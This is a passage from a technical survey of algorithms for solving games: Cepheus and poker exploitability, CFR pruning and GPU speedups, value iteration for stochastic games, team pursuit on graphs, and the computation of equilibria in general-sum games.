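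An iteration took 61 minutes on average. The computation ran for 1,579 iterations, or 68.5 days, and used 900 core-years. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. The value of the game to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand, which proves that the dealer has the advantage.

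Cepheus plays the strategy from the last iteration, not the average. The convergence theorem covers only the average, but in practice the current strategy of CFR+ also tends to approach equilibrium, and here it was less exploitable than the average. Bowling and colleagues computed the exploitability of the final strategy directly, so their result doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Could a lifetime of play expose the error?

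Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution gives each player a strategy that achieves the game's value when played from the start, and "essentially" means that a human lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to show with statistical confidence that the strategy isn't exact.

"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" bases its threshold for exploitability on a player who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off, and always makes the best possible response. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result per hand over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,320,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb. A normally distributed result is at least 1.64 standard deviations below its mean one time in 20, and 1.64 × 0.64 is 1.05 mbb. If exploitability is below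 1.05 mbb, even a perfect opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of not being ahead after a lifetime. At an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, the chance is about 6 per cent.

This is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a perfect opponent uses the usual 5 per cent significance test to decide whether the strategy is exact. The opponent would reject exactness if their average winnings over a lifetime were above 1.05 mbb per hand. With a true average of 0.986 and a standard deviation of 0.64, they would detect the error in about 46 per cent of lifetimes. To detect it 95 per cent of the time, they would need about 280 million hands, or four and a half lifetimes.

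The experiment would need fewer hands if each deal were played twice, with the seats swapped the second time, because much of the luck would cancel out. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the article, uses this method to test Cepheus against earlier programs. Two million hands played this way gave margins of error between 2.4 and 3.0 mbb for most opponents, compared with about 6.9 mbb for two million ordinary hands. If the reduction were similar against a perfect opponent, a single lifetime of play would probably be enough. One person would remember the cards from the first time, but two people or a computer could run the experiment.

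The assumption of a perfect opponent is very strong, though. Finding the best response takes a computation over the whole game, and opponents who haven't done it win much less than the exploitability. The 2017 article measured both for the earlier programs, in mbb per hand:

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
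| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did but was much more exploitable, so match results are a poor measure of distance from equilibrium. Human visitors to the project's website did worse than any of these programs. Among those who had played at least 500 hands, even the best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. The claim about a lifetime of play is therefore safe for human opponents, but a computer that knew the best response could expose the error quickly.

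### Skipping poor actions for a while

Cepheus visited the whole tree in every iteration, including the parts below actions that neither player was using. CFR can skip some of these parts without changing the result. If the opponent's current strategy never leads to a position, π_−i is 0 there, and nothing below it affects player i's regrets in that iteration. According to Brown and Sandholm, skipping these positions makes CFR up to 30 times faster in some games.

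*Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) also skips the player's own poor actions. Regret matching gives an action with negative regret a probability of zero, and the regret can rise only by a limited amount per iteration. If an action has a regret of −600 and can gain at most 6 per iteration, the solver can skip everything below it for 100 iterations. It then covers the skipped iterations in a single pass, in which the player makes the best response to the opponent's average strategy over those iterations. The opponent's regrets are unaffected because the player never chose the action during those iterations. In experiments, this made CFR about ten times faster, with a larger speedup in larger games.

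Their 2016 method also saves memory. It skips an action only if the action's regret would still be negative if the player had played a best response below it in every iteration so far. The solver can then delete all the regrets stored below the action. If it later has to explore the action again, it reconstructs them from a best response to the opponent's average strategy over the whole run. The published version, *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning*, reports a sevenfold reduction in memory. The solver still has to store the whole game in the early iterations unless it starts from the solution of a smaller version of the game.

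Regret-based pruning temporarily skips actions that have done badly so far and checks them again later. It can therefore skip many useless actions that aren't dominated, whereas removing an action permanently as dominated requires proof that it is never better, whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm prove that, in zero-sum games, their 2016 method eventually skips every action that isn't part of a best response to some equilibrium strategy. They also prove that the number of times it visits certain poor actions grows only with the logarithm of the number of iterations, T.

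This still leaves some useless moves. In the earlier table with rows (6, 1, 0), (3, 3, 3) and (0, 1, 6), no equilibrium uses the top row, but it is a best response to the equilibrium strategy that mixes Left and Right equally. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the solver will skip it. In some games pruning saves nothing, and *Lazy-CFR* (2018) notes that the solver can then need as much computation as plain CFR.

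CFR+ is hard to combine with pruning because it erases the negative regrets that determine how long pruning can skip an action. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2015 that the speed-up from their pruning method carries over to CFR+. But *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes CFR+ as incompatible with modern pruning techniques, unlike many of the new variants it introduces. These variants give less weight to regrets from early iterations instead of resetting them, and one of them outperformed CFR+ in every game they tested.

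### Faster iterations in 2026

Recent work has also made each iteration much faster without changing what it computes. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once, but CFR usually moves through the tree one node at a time. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (May 2026), Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as a series of operations on matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each level of a player's decision tree has its own matrix, so one multiplication moves all the probabilities down a level or all the values up one. On a GPU, this was up to 18,889 times faster than the Python version of CFR in OpenSpiel, a widely used research library, and up to 3,413 times faster than the C++ version.

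These factors depend heavily on the choice of comparison, since OpenSpiel puts readability ahead of speed. Li and Huang reported in *GPU-CFR* in September 2026 that an iteration of Kim and Sandholm's program still takes longer than an iteration of an optimised CPU solver. Each GPU operation lasts only microseconds, so most of the time goes into starting them.

Because only the numbers change between iterations, Li and Huang's program goes through the game once before solving begins and converts the tree into fixed lists of nodes, edges and information sets. It also multiplies the chance probabilities into the final payoffs, so it never has to recalculate them. The GPU then records the sequence of operations for one iteration and repeats it with a single command.

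On eight games, GPU-CFR was 29.8 to 80.4 times faster per iteration than Kim and Sandholm's program on the same GPU. Most of the gain comes from the fixed lists, because GPU-CFR running on eight CPU threads was still 2.2 to 51.1 times faster than the earlier program on the GPU. An iteration of CFR+ takes 0.4 milliseconds for part of a no-limit hold'em hand with 83,040 information sets.

The update rule is unchanged, so the solver needs the same number of iterations to reach a given accuracy. Running 80 times as many iterations in the same time would reduce the 1/√T bound by a factor of about 9.

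Neither program lets a larger game fit in memory, as Kim and Sandholm acknowledge about theirs. GPU-CFR uses about 570 bytes per node of the tree. Limit hold'em has 3.16 × 10^17 states, so it would need 180 million TB, or several million TB if suit symmetries reduced the tree as much as they reduce the number of information sets. Cepheus used 10.9 TB because its designers compressed the data and handled all the private hands at a position together. Kim and Sandholm suggest combining their method with the Cepheus design, so that each computer in the cluster would also process its own subgames in parallel.

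### Which equilibrium the solver returns

When Cepheus is the dealer, it calls as its first action only 0.06 per cent of the time and otherwise raises or folds. Bowling and colleagues caution that other equilibria may involve different play, and which equilibrium is found can depend on the solver.

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared solvers on six small games whose equilibria are all known. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player in equilibrium can bet a jack with any probability from 0 to 1/3, as long as they bet a king three times as often. CFR+ produced a probability of 0.068 for betting the jack. R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, produced 0.180, close to the 0.201 of the equilibrium with the most random play, as measured by entropy.

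Leal also tested the solvers on 180 random zero-sum games in which one player has many equilibrium strategies. R-NaD and CFR+ both converged in 162 of them. R-NaD found the most random equilibrium every time, while CFR+ returned a less random one in 94 per cent of the games. In three of the six original games, whose sets of equilibria are symmetric, CFR, CFR+ and R-NaD all reached practically the same equilibrium.

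The cause isn't clear. Leal tested an obvious candidate, the step in regret matching that ignores negative regrets, but replacing it with a smooth formula moved the strategies even further from the most random equilibrium. R-NaD finds the most random equilibrium when it starts from equal probabilities and a different one when it starts elsewhere, so Leal presents the general rule for R-NaD as a conjecture.

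In a zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium doesn't affect what a player is guaranteed, but it can affect how much the player gains from an opponent's mistakes. In Kuhn poker, the more random equilibrium did better against flawed opponents, but the differences in Leal's tests were all below 0.02. Neither choice was consistently better in the single-stage games.

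## Team pursuit on a graph: exact solutions of small games guiding search in a large one

Every game so far ends after a limited number of moves, and the solvers depend on that limit. Backward induction starts at the last stage, and counterfactual regret minimisation passes payoffs up from the endings. A chase through a street network has no natural last stage, because the players can return to the same junctions indefinitely. A position can therefore lead back to itself, so a solver that values later positions first has nowhere to start. The grid pursuit in the earlier comparison avoided this problem only by stopping after a fixed number of moves.

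The number of positions is still finite, and in *Stochastic Games* (1953) Shapley showed how to find all their values together. His method works well for one pursuer and one evader, but each additional player multiplies the number of positions. In *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026), Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras therefore solve only small chases this way and use the solutions to guide a search of the large one.

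### Shapley's value iteration

Shapley assumed that every move has some chance of ending the game. This has the same effect as discounting later rewards by a factor β below 1 per move. A 5 per cent chance of ending corresponds to β = 0.95.

The solver gives every position s a starting estimate V_0(s), such as 0, and then updates all the estimates in rounds:

V_(k+1)(s) = the value of the matrix game with entries R(s, a, b) + β · V_k(s′).

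Here R(s, a, b) is the row player's immediate reward when the players choose a and b, and s′ is the position that follows. If chance picks s′, the solver averages over the possible next positions. When all the estimates start at 0, V_k(s) is the value of a game that starts at s and stops after k moves. Value iteration is therefore backward induction on longer and longer games, with one stored value per position.

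The estimates converge because their errors shrink in every round. If the estimates are off by at most δ, the entries of each table are off by at most βδ, and so are the new estimates, as in backward induction. If no single reward exceeds M in size, the total discounted reward can't exceed M/(1 − β). *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) uses Shapley's proof to show that the error after k rounds is then at most β^k · M/(1 − β).

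In a chase where catching the only evader earns 1 point and an escape loses 1, all values lie between −1 and 1, so the starting error is at most 1. With β = 0.95, the solver needs 135 rounds to bring the error below 0.001, and about 45 more for each further decimal place. With β = 0.99, it needs 688 rounds to reach the same error of 0.001. The solver can stop once the changes are small enough, because if a round changes no estimate by more than d, the remaining error is at most dβ/(1 − β), which is 19d for β = 0.95.

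To get strategies, the solver computes the solution of each table once more with the final estimates. A player then uses the same mixture every time the game reaches a given position. If the estimates are off by ε, this strategy can fall short of the value by up to 2βε/(1 − β), or 38ε for β = 0.95.

A game with a single position shows the method at work. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, describe a player who is hiding and wants to get home dry, and an opponent who has one snowball:

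| | Throw | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 0 | 1 |
| **Hide** | 1 | βv |

Running into the snowball loses. Running while the opponent waits wins, and so does hiding while the opponent throws, because the snowball is then gone. If one hides and the other waits, they are back where they started, with value v. The formula for two-by-two tables turns the update into v_(k+1) = 1/(2 − βv_k), which gives these estimates:

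| Rounds | β = 0.5 | β = 0.95 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.586 | 0.814 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.586 | 0.817 | 0.990 |
| True value | 0.586 | 0.817 | 1 |

The true value for β = 0.5 is 2 − √2, which is irrational, whereas every value in Goofspiel is a fraction. An exact solver has to describe irrational values by the equations they satisfy. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2012) gives algorithms that do this in polynomial time if the number of positions stays constant. A later algorithm, from *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2018), runs in time polynomial in the number of pure strategies that pick one move per position. One pursuer and one evader on a graph of 50 nodes have 2,500 positions, and a player with five moves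 at each has 5^2500 such strategies. For a chase, an "exact" solution in practice means value iteration, or a similar method, run until the remaining error is negligible.

### Without discounting, patience becomes the problem

In the last column of the table, delay carries no penalty. The estimate after k rounds is k/(k + 1), so each further decimal place takes ten times as many rounds. It is also no longer safe to stop when the estimate barely changes. In the hundredth round it rises by only 0.0001 but is still 0.01 too low.

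The value of the undiscounted game is 1, yet no strategy guarantees it. A player who runs with probability ε in each round gets home with probability at least 1 − ε, because the opponent's best reply is to throw at once. The player must run at some point to win, since the opponent can otherwise wait forever. Reducing ε improves the guarantee but lengthens the game, which takes 1/ε rounds on average against an opponent who keeps waiting. The *patience* of a strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses.

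Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen linked seven such games in a row in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (2009). Dante has to climb seven terraces of Purgatory. On each one, Lucifer hides a penny and Dante guesses which side is up. A correct guess takes Dante to the next terrace. Wrongly guessing heads sends him back to the first, and wrongly guessing tails loses the game. Dante should therefore rarely guess tails, but if he never did, Lucifer could keep him on the first terrace forever by always choosing tails.

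Dante can win with probability at least 1 − ε by guessing tails with probability ε² on the top terrace and squaring the probability for each terrace below. For ε = 1/4, this means 1/16 on the seventh terrace, 1/256 on the sixth, 1/65,536 on the fifth, and about 10^−77 on the first. Other strategies are less extreme, but any that wins with probability 3/4 must use some probability of at most (1/12)^32, or about 2.9 × 10^−35. Hansen and colleagues give 3.4 × 10^−34, which appears to be a slip, since 12^32 is 3.4 × 10^34. Lucifer can then keep Dante in Purgatory for an expected 10^25 years or so, at one guess a day. Adapting to Lucifer's past choices doesn't get Dante out much faster. If Dante flips a fair coin each day instead, he reaches Paradise within a week with probability 1/128.

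The exponent doubles with every terrace, so the patience grows doubly exponentially, and writing the strategy out as ordinary fractions takes exponential space. Value iteration is slow for the same reason. Its estimate after k rounds is Dante's chance of winning within k guesses, which stays low until k is extremely large. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) prove in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* that with 20 terraces, the estimate is at most 0.003 after any number of rounds below 2^1024, although the true value is 1. They also ran strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a strategy against the opponent's best reply, on the seven-terrace game, and after 100 million rounds it had reached 0.248.

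Value iteration can converge slowly even in a game with a single position. Suppose Lucifer picks a number from 1 to 10 and Dante tries to guess it, starting again if his guess is too low and losing if it is too high. After 36 million rounds of value iteration, the estimate is still at least 0.1 below the game's value.

These are worst cases, and many games converge much sooner, but a solver needs a way to detect convergence. Grobelna and colleagues compute a falling upper bound alongside the rising estimate and stop when the two are close. The obvious upper bound, which starts at 1 and uses the same update, can get stuck wherever the players can cycle between positions. For example, a position that leads only to itself has no chance of reaching the goal, but its upper bound stays at 1. According to Grobelna and colleagues, two earlier stopping rules contained errors, and theirs is the first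 that works. It doesn't improve the doubly exponential worst case.

Adding a mild discount doesn't solve the problem in general. The discounted values approach the undiscounted one as β approaches 1, but Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, have to use discount factors doubly exponentially close to 1. They show that approximate values always have a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, without the subroutine for NP problems that earlier results needed. Finding the values in polynomial time remains an open problem, even for games where players take turns.

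### How positions multiply with the team

In a pursuit game on a graph, every player stands on a node and in each round either moves to a neighbouring node or stays put. With V nodes and n players there are V^n joint positions. A solver has to treat each team as one player whose move is a combination of its members' moves, so each added member multiplies the number of moves the team can make. The table gives the numbers for a graph of 50 nodes with up to five moves per player. The times assume 135 rounds and a speed of 10,000 payoff tables per second regardless of their size, which understates the time for the largest game.

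| Players | Joint positions | Table at each position | Entries per round | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pursuer, 1 evader | 2,500 | 5 × 5 | 62,500 | 34 seconds |
| 2 pursuers, 1 evader | 125,000 | 25 × 5 | 15.6 million | 28 minutes |
| 3 pursuers, 2 evaders | 312.5 million | 125 × 25 | 977 billion | 49 days |

Each additional player multiplies the number of entries by 250. Members of a team are interchangeable, so a solver can skip arrangements that differ only in which teammate stands where. This reduces the number of positions in the largest game to about 28 million, an eleventh of the original number, which is a smaller reduction than removing one player would give.

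### Splitting a chase into small ones

Kumar and colleagues solve two games in advance on the same graph, one with a single pursuer and one with two pursuers, each against one evader. The pursuing team earns 1 for each capture and loses 1 for each evader that reaches an exit, with β = 0.95. The solutions, which they call exact, are exact to the precision of an iterative solver.

The simplest use of the solutions is to divide the players into groups and let each group play its small game. With three pursuers and two evaders, one evader gets two pursuers and the other gets one. There are two choices of evader for the pair and three choices of pursuer to leave out of it, which makes six splits. In the following example, with invented values, the pursuers are 1, 2 and 3 and the evaders are A and B:

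| Pair | Value | Single pursuer | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 against A | 0.9 | 3 against B | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 against A | 0.4 | 2 against B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 against A | 0.3 | 1 against B | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1 and 2 against B | 0.2 | 3 against A | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1 and 3 against B | 0.0 | 2 against A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 3 against B | 0.8 | 1 against A | 0.3 | 1.1 |

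The last split has the highest sum, so the team uses it for the current move and then compares all six again from the new position.

In the discounted game, the pursuers can guarantee at least 1.1. Each group can secure the value of its own small game whatever the evaders do, and catching the other group's evader by chance can only help. But the true value may be much higher, because splitting the pursuers rules out plans in which all three close in on one evader and then turn to the other.

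### Searching with the small solutions

*Primitive-Guided Tree Search* is designed to recover this coordination. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search over the joint moves of both teams and uses the exact solutions of the small games in two places.

The first is the choice of moves to consider. Four pursuers with five moves each have 625 joint moves, and the evader's five moves bring the total to 3,125 combinations at every position. The program instead takes the three or four pursuers nearest to each evader and, for each pursuer and each pair among them, samples moves from the equilibrium of the matching small game. Four pursuers give four singles and six pairs. The program also adds some shortest-path moves toward opponents and exits, and a few random moves, in case the small solutions miss a good move.

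The second is the estimate of unfinished positions, which the program makes by adding up small-game values. Comparing every split would take too long with larger teams, so the program matches pairs first and then assigns the remaining pursuers singly. In the example, it would pick the best pair, 1 and 2 against A, for 0.9. That leaves pursuer 3 against B at −0.2, and the estimate is 0.7 instead of 1.1. With several pairs there is an error that makes the estimate too high, because the shortcut allows one pursuer to belong to two pairs and counts that pursuer twice.

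Kumar and colleagues tested two rules for picking moves during the search, regret matching and UCT. The regret-matching version plays a mixed strategy, while the UCT version always plays the move with the best average. Both look two to four moves ahead, run 1,000 or 2,000 simulations, and take about half a second per decision. Solving the two-pursuer game beforehand took about a minute on a 49-node grid, 49 minutes on a 151-node map of Atlanta, and six and a half hours on the 200-node map of the board game Scotland Yard.

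### Results against fixed and adaptive evaders

The running example has three pursuers and two evaders, but all the experiments have one evader because the programs used for comparison can't handle more. The reported numbers of positions match teams of four pursuers. The evader wins if it reaches an exit within six moves on the grids or nine on the maps. Otherwise, the pursuers win.

The next table gives each program's score against the evader's best fixed route to an exit. The scores are probably the share of matches without an escape, because none is negative and several are exactly 0, even though the rules set the penalty for an escape at −1. "Interception" is a simple rule that moves the pursuers toward the evader's likely path, and "Split only" uses the solutions of the small games without search. MT-PSRO is related to the double oracle and trains neural networks as best responses, and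 NSGZero is a tree search guided by neural networks.

| Graph | Interception | Split only | MT-PSRO | NSGZero | Guided search, regret matching | Guided search, UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid 1 (easy)** | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Grid 2 (hard)** | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| **Scotland Yard** | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| **Atlanta** | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

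The two learned programs do much better against an evader who takes a shortest path, as the evaders in their training did. Against such evaders, NSGZero scores 0.98 on Scotland Yard and 1.0 on Atlanta, at least as high as the guided search. But on both maps, an evader who takes a certain longer route beats NSGZero every time.

Removing parts of the guided search shows how much the small solutions contribute. These are scores on the same measure, with the regret-matching version first and the UCT version second:

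| Graph | Full program | Simple rules suggest the moves | No two-pursuer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid 1 (easy)** | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.65, 0.81 |
| **Grid 2 (hard)** | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.27, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| **Scotland Yard** | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.12 |
| **Atlanta** | 0.89, 0.94 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.69 |

The two-pursuer solutions matter most on Scotland Yard, where the program plays poorly without them. This suggests that much of its strength comes from information about how two pursuers trap an evader, which one-pursuer solutions can't provide.

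The measure in both tables, which Kumar and colleagues call worst-case utility, covers only evaders who commit to a route in advance. A real opponent sees where the pursuers are going and can turn back. On the hard grid, the regret-matching pursuers score 0.46 against the best fixed route, but only 0.07 when the evader uses the UCT version of the same search. Splitting without search scores 0.15 against that evader, so Kumar and colleagues' claim that their pursuers consistently do best against searching evaders doesn't hold there. It does hold on Scotland Yard, even with a limit of 20 moves, where the guided search scores between 0.87 and 0.96 and the two learned programs score at most 0.18.

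None of these scores bounds the program's exploitability. A split guarantees a minimum value, but the search doesn't, because a wrong estimate may lead it to abandon the split. Under Becker and Sunberg's bound for a full-depth search, searching four moves at β = 0.95 would reduce an error in the estimates by only 19 per cent, and nobody has bounded that error. The small games also differ from the matches in having no time limit. A small game in which the evader is never caught and never escapes is worth 0, while in a match the pursuers win if time runs out. Discounting distorts the values further, since an escape after 20 moves counts for only 36 per cent as much as an immediate one.

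It should be possible to measure how far the search is from equilibrium on the grids. Matches there last six moves, so backward induction can start from the last move. Four interchangeable pursuers and one evader have 13.3 million joint positions, and covering each position for every number of moves left would require solving about 80 million tables. At 10,000 tables per second, this would take a little over two hours. Kumar and colleagues don't report this measurement.

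## Three players, or interests only partly opposed

In the chase, all the pursuers shared one goal, so the solver could treat them as a single player facing a single opponent. Almost every method so far depends on two sides with opposite interests. If the players also share some interests, or if a third player has separate goals, a position may have several equilibria with different payoffs, which leaves backward induction with no single number to pass back to the previous stage.

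### Positions without a value

In this game, two friends want to meet but prefer different places. Each cell shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Up and Left form an equilibrium, and so do Down and Right. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses their preferred place with probability 2/3, and both earn 2/3 on average. The row player gets 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria without losing anything. Here, if the row player aims for the first equilibrium and the column player for the second, they play Up and Right and both get nothing.

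The linear program (LP) for zero-sum games can still be solved here. It finds the most that the row player can guarantee against an opponent who wants to minimise the row player's payoff, but the column player has no reason to do that. The LP's solution is to play Up with probability 1/3, which guarantees 2/3. The row player does not use this strategy in any of the three equilibria.

Alpha-beta pruning rejects a move once it finds a reply that is bad enough for the player who made the move. This works in zero-sum games because such a reply is good for the opponent, but in a general-sum game the reply may hurt both players, and the opponent would then avoid it. Serialised bounds fail too, because they assume that moving second is never a disadvantage. In the meeting game, the row player gets 2 by moving first and 1 by moving second, so the supposed lower bound is above the upper bound. The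 mixed equilibrium gives the row player 2/3, which is below both.

Removing dominated actions is still valid in these games. Ganzfried proves that, for any number of players, every equilibrium of the reduced game extends to an equilibrium of the original.

### Eighty-one ways to continue

Suppose that two players first choose whether to cooperate or cheat:

| | Cooperate | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
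| **Cheat** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

They see the result and then each choose A or B. They get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. This second stage has three equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/4, which gives each an expected payoff of 3/4.

The first stage can end in four ways, so there are four second-stage positions with three equilibria each. A solver can combine these in 3⁴ = 81 ways, and each combination gives a different table for the first stage. Four of them are:

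| Second stage | Equilibria of the first stage | Total payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A after every result | Both cheat | 4, 4 |
| B after every result | Both cheat | 2, 2 |
| A if both cooperated, otherwise B | Both cooperate | 6, 6 |
| | Both cheat | 2, 2 |
| | Both mix equally | 3.5, 3.5 |
| A if only the row player cheated, otherwise B | Row player cheats, column player cooperates | 7, 3 |

If the second stage is the same whatever happens in the first, both players cheat in the first, because cheating earns one point more against either choice. But if A follows only when both cooperated, a player who cheats gains one point in the first stage and loses two in the second. Both players can cooperate in equilibrium in 12 of the 81 combinations. The first stage has three equilibria in 18 combinations and one in the other 63, so the whole game has 3 × 18 + 63 = 117 subgame-perfect equilibria.

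Storing one value for each distinct position, as Rhoads and Bartholdi did for Goofspiel, would lose most of these equilibria. The four second-stage positions offer the same choices and payoffs, so a solver that ignores how the players got there would treat them as one. It would find only three equilibria, and both players cheat in all of them. In a zero-sum game the same shortcut is harmless, because all equilibria of a position have the same value.

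The number of combinations grows very quickly. With two moves per player and three stages, there are 16 last-stage positions. If each has three equilibria, the solver faces 3^16, or about 43 million, combinations before it reaches the second stage. A program that keeps the first equilibrium it finds at each position avoids this work, but its solution then depends on an arbitrary choice at every position.

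### Listing every equilibrium

*Recursive Lexicographical Search* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2016) presents an algorithm that systematically lists the equilibria of games with finitely many positions in which play can't return to a position after leaving it. In one example, two competing firms invest in cheaper production technology. Neither firm's costs can rise, so a solver can start from the lowest possible costs and work backward, even if the game has no fixed last stage.

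The algorithm writes each choice of equilibria as a string of digits, with one digit per position. In the cooperation game, the first four digits give the equilibrium in each second-stage position, numbered 0, 1 or 2, and the last digit gives the equilibrium at the opening. The steps are:

1. Start with 00000. Solve the second-stage positions, use their first equilibria to fill in the opening table, and find all of its equilibria.
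2. Go through the possible values of the last digit. Each gives an equilibrium of the whole game.
3. When the opening has no more equilibria, increase the digit before it, as in counting, and set the last digit back to 0.
4. Solve the opening again with the new payoffs and return to step 2. Stop when no digit can increase.

The positions nearest the end of the game come first in the string, so their digits change least often. The solver keeps their solutions and recomputes only the positions that depend on the changed digit.

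The number of values a digit can take depends on the digits before it. In the cooperation game, only 117 of the 3⁵ = 243 possible strings of 0s, 1s and 2s describe an equilibrium, because most opening tables have only one equilibrium. Solving a table shows how many equilibria it has, so the algorithm can skip the other strings.

It finds all *Markov perfect* equilibria, in which the players' strategies depend only on the current position. In the cooperation game, it finds 117 if the position includes the result of the first stage and three if it doesn't. It also needs a method that finds every equilibrium of each single stage, and the list may be too long to write out. The chase on a graph doesn't qualify, because the players can go back to earlier positions.

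### Three players and irrational probabilities

A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, finds one (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026). A three-player game whose payoffs are fractions may have no such equilibrium, even when each player has only two moves.

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. Tails always pays 0. Heads pays:

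- player 1: 3 if player 2 also shows heads, minus 1, and minus another 1 if player 3 shows heads
- player 2: 1, plus 1 if player 3 shows heads, minus 3 if player 1 shows heads
- player 3: 1, minus 3 if players 1 and 2 both show heads.

Let x, y and z be the three players' probabilities of heads. Player 1 prefers heads when y is above (1 + z)/3, and player 2 prefers heads when x is below (1 + z)/3. For any z, players 1 and 2 are both playing best replies only when x = y = (1 + z)/3, because if either plays a pure strategy, the other's best reply gives that player a reason to switch.

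Player 3 earns 1 − 3xy by showing heads. If z were 0, this payoff would be 2/3, so player 3 would switch to heads. If z were 1, it would be −1/3, so player 3 would switch to tails. Player 3 must therefore mix, which requires 3xy = 1. The only equilibrium is x = y = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 and z = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732.

All the payoffs are whole numbers, but no equilibrium can be written as fractions. As in the snowball game, an exact solver has to return equations, here 3x² = 1, and a range that identifies the right root. The resulting values become payoffs at the stage before, so the equations get more complicated with each earlier stage.

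### How hard it is to find one equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the difficulty is in finding one. This difficulty is usually described through a problem called *End-of-Line*, which concerns a network whose nodes have n-bit names. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Two small programs compute the node before and the node after any given node. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or the start of another.

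A solution always exists because every path with a start also has an end. You can find it by following the arrows, but with 100-bit names that could take 2^100, or about 10^30, steps. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time.

Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, credit Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou with proving that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three or more players, and Chen, Deng and Teng with proving it for two. Both results hold even for approximate equilibria, where the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria would therefore make every problem in PPAD, including End-of-Line, solvable in polynomial time. Whether such an algorithm exists is an open question.

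This matters less for a game with many small stages. When two players have five moves each, a solver can try every pairing of the sets of moves they might use. Each player has 31 possible sets, so there are 961 pairings, and each requires only a small system of linear constraints. With 20 moves each, there are about 10^12 pairings, which makes the method impractical. When the stages are small, the larger obstacles are the number of positions and the number of ways to combine their equilibria.

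Approximate equilibria are easier to find. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a short list of moves, with repeats allowed. For N moves per player, the list's length is proportional to (log N)/ε². If you draw each player's list at random from their strategy in an exact equilibrium, the average payoffs of the N moves will probably all stay close to their original values, so suitable lists must exist. The algorithm has to try all the lists because it has no exact equilibrium to draw from.

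The running time is N raised to a multiple of log N/ε². For a fixed ε, this is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It is still far too slow to use. With 1,000 moves and ε = 0.1, the lists have about 700 entries even without the constant factor, and each player has roughly 10^495 of them. An exhaustive search over the sets of moves a player might use has only 2^1000, or about 10^301, sets per player. The quasi-polynomial method is therefore slower at this size, although it becomes faster once N is large enough.

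An ε-equilibrium also need not resemble an exact one. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) has an example in which all players choose B and each could gain only a small amount δ by deviating, but the game's only exact equilibrium is as far as possible from everyone choosing B.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

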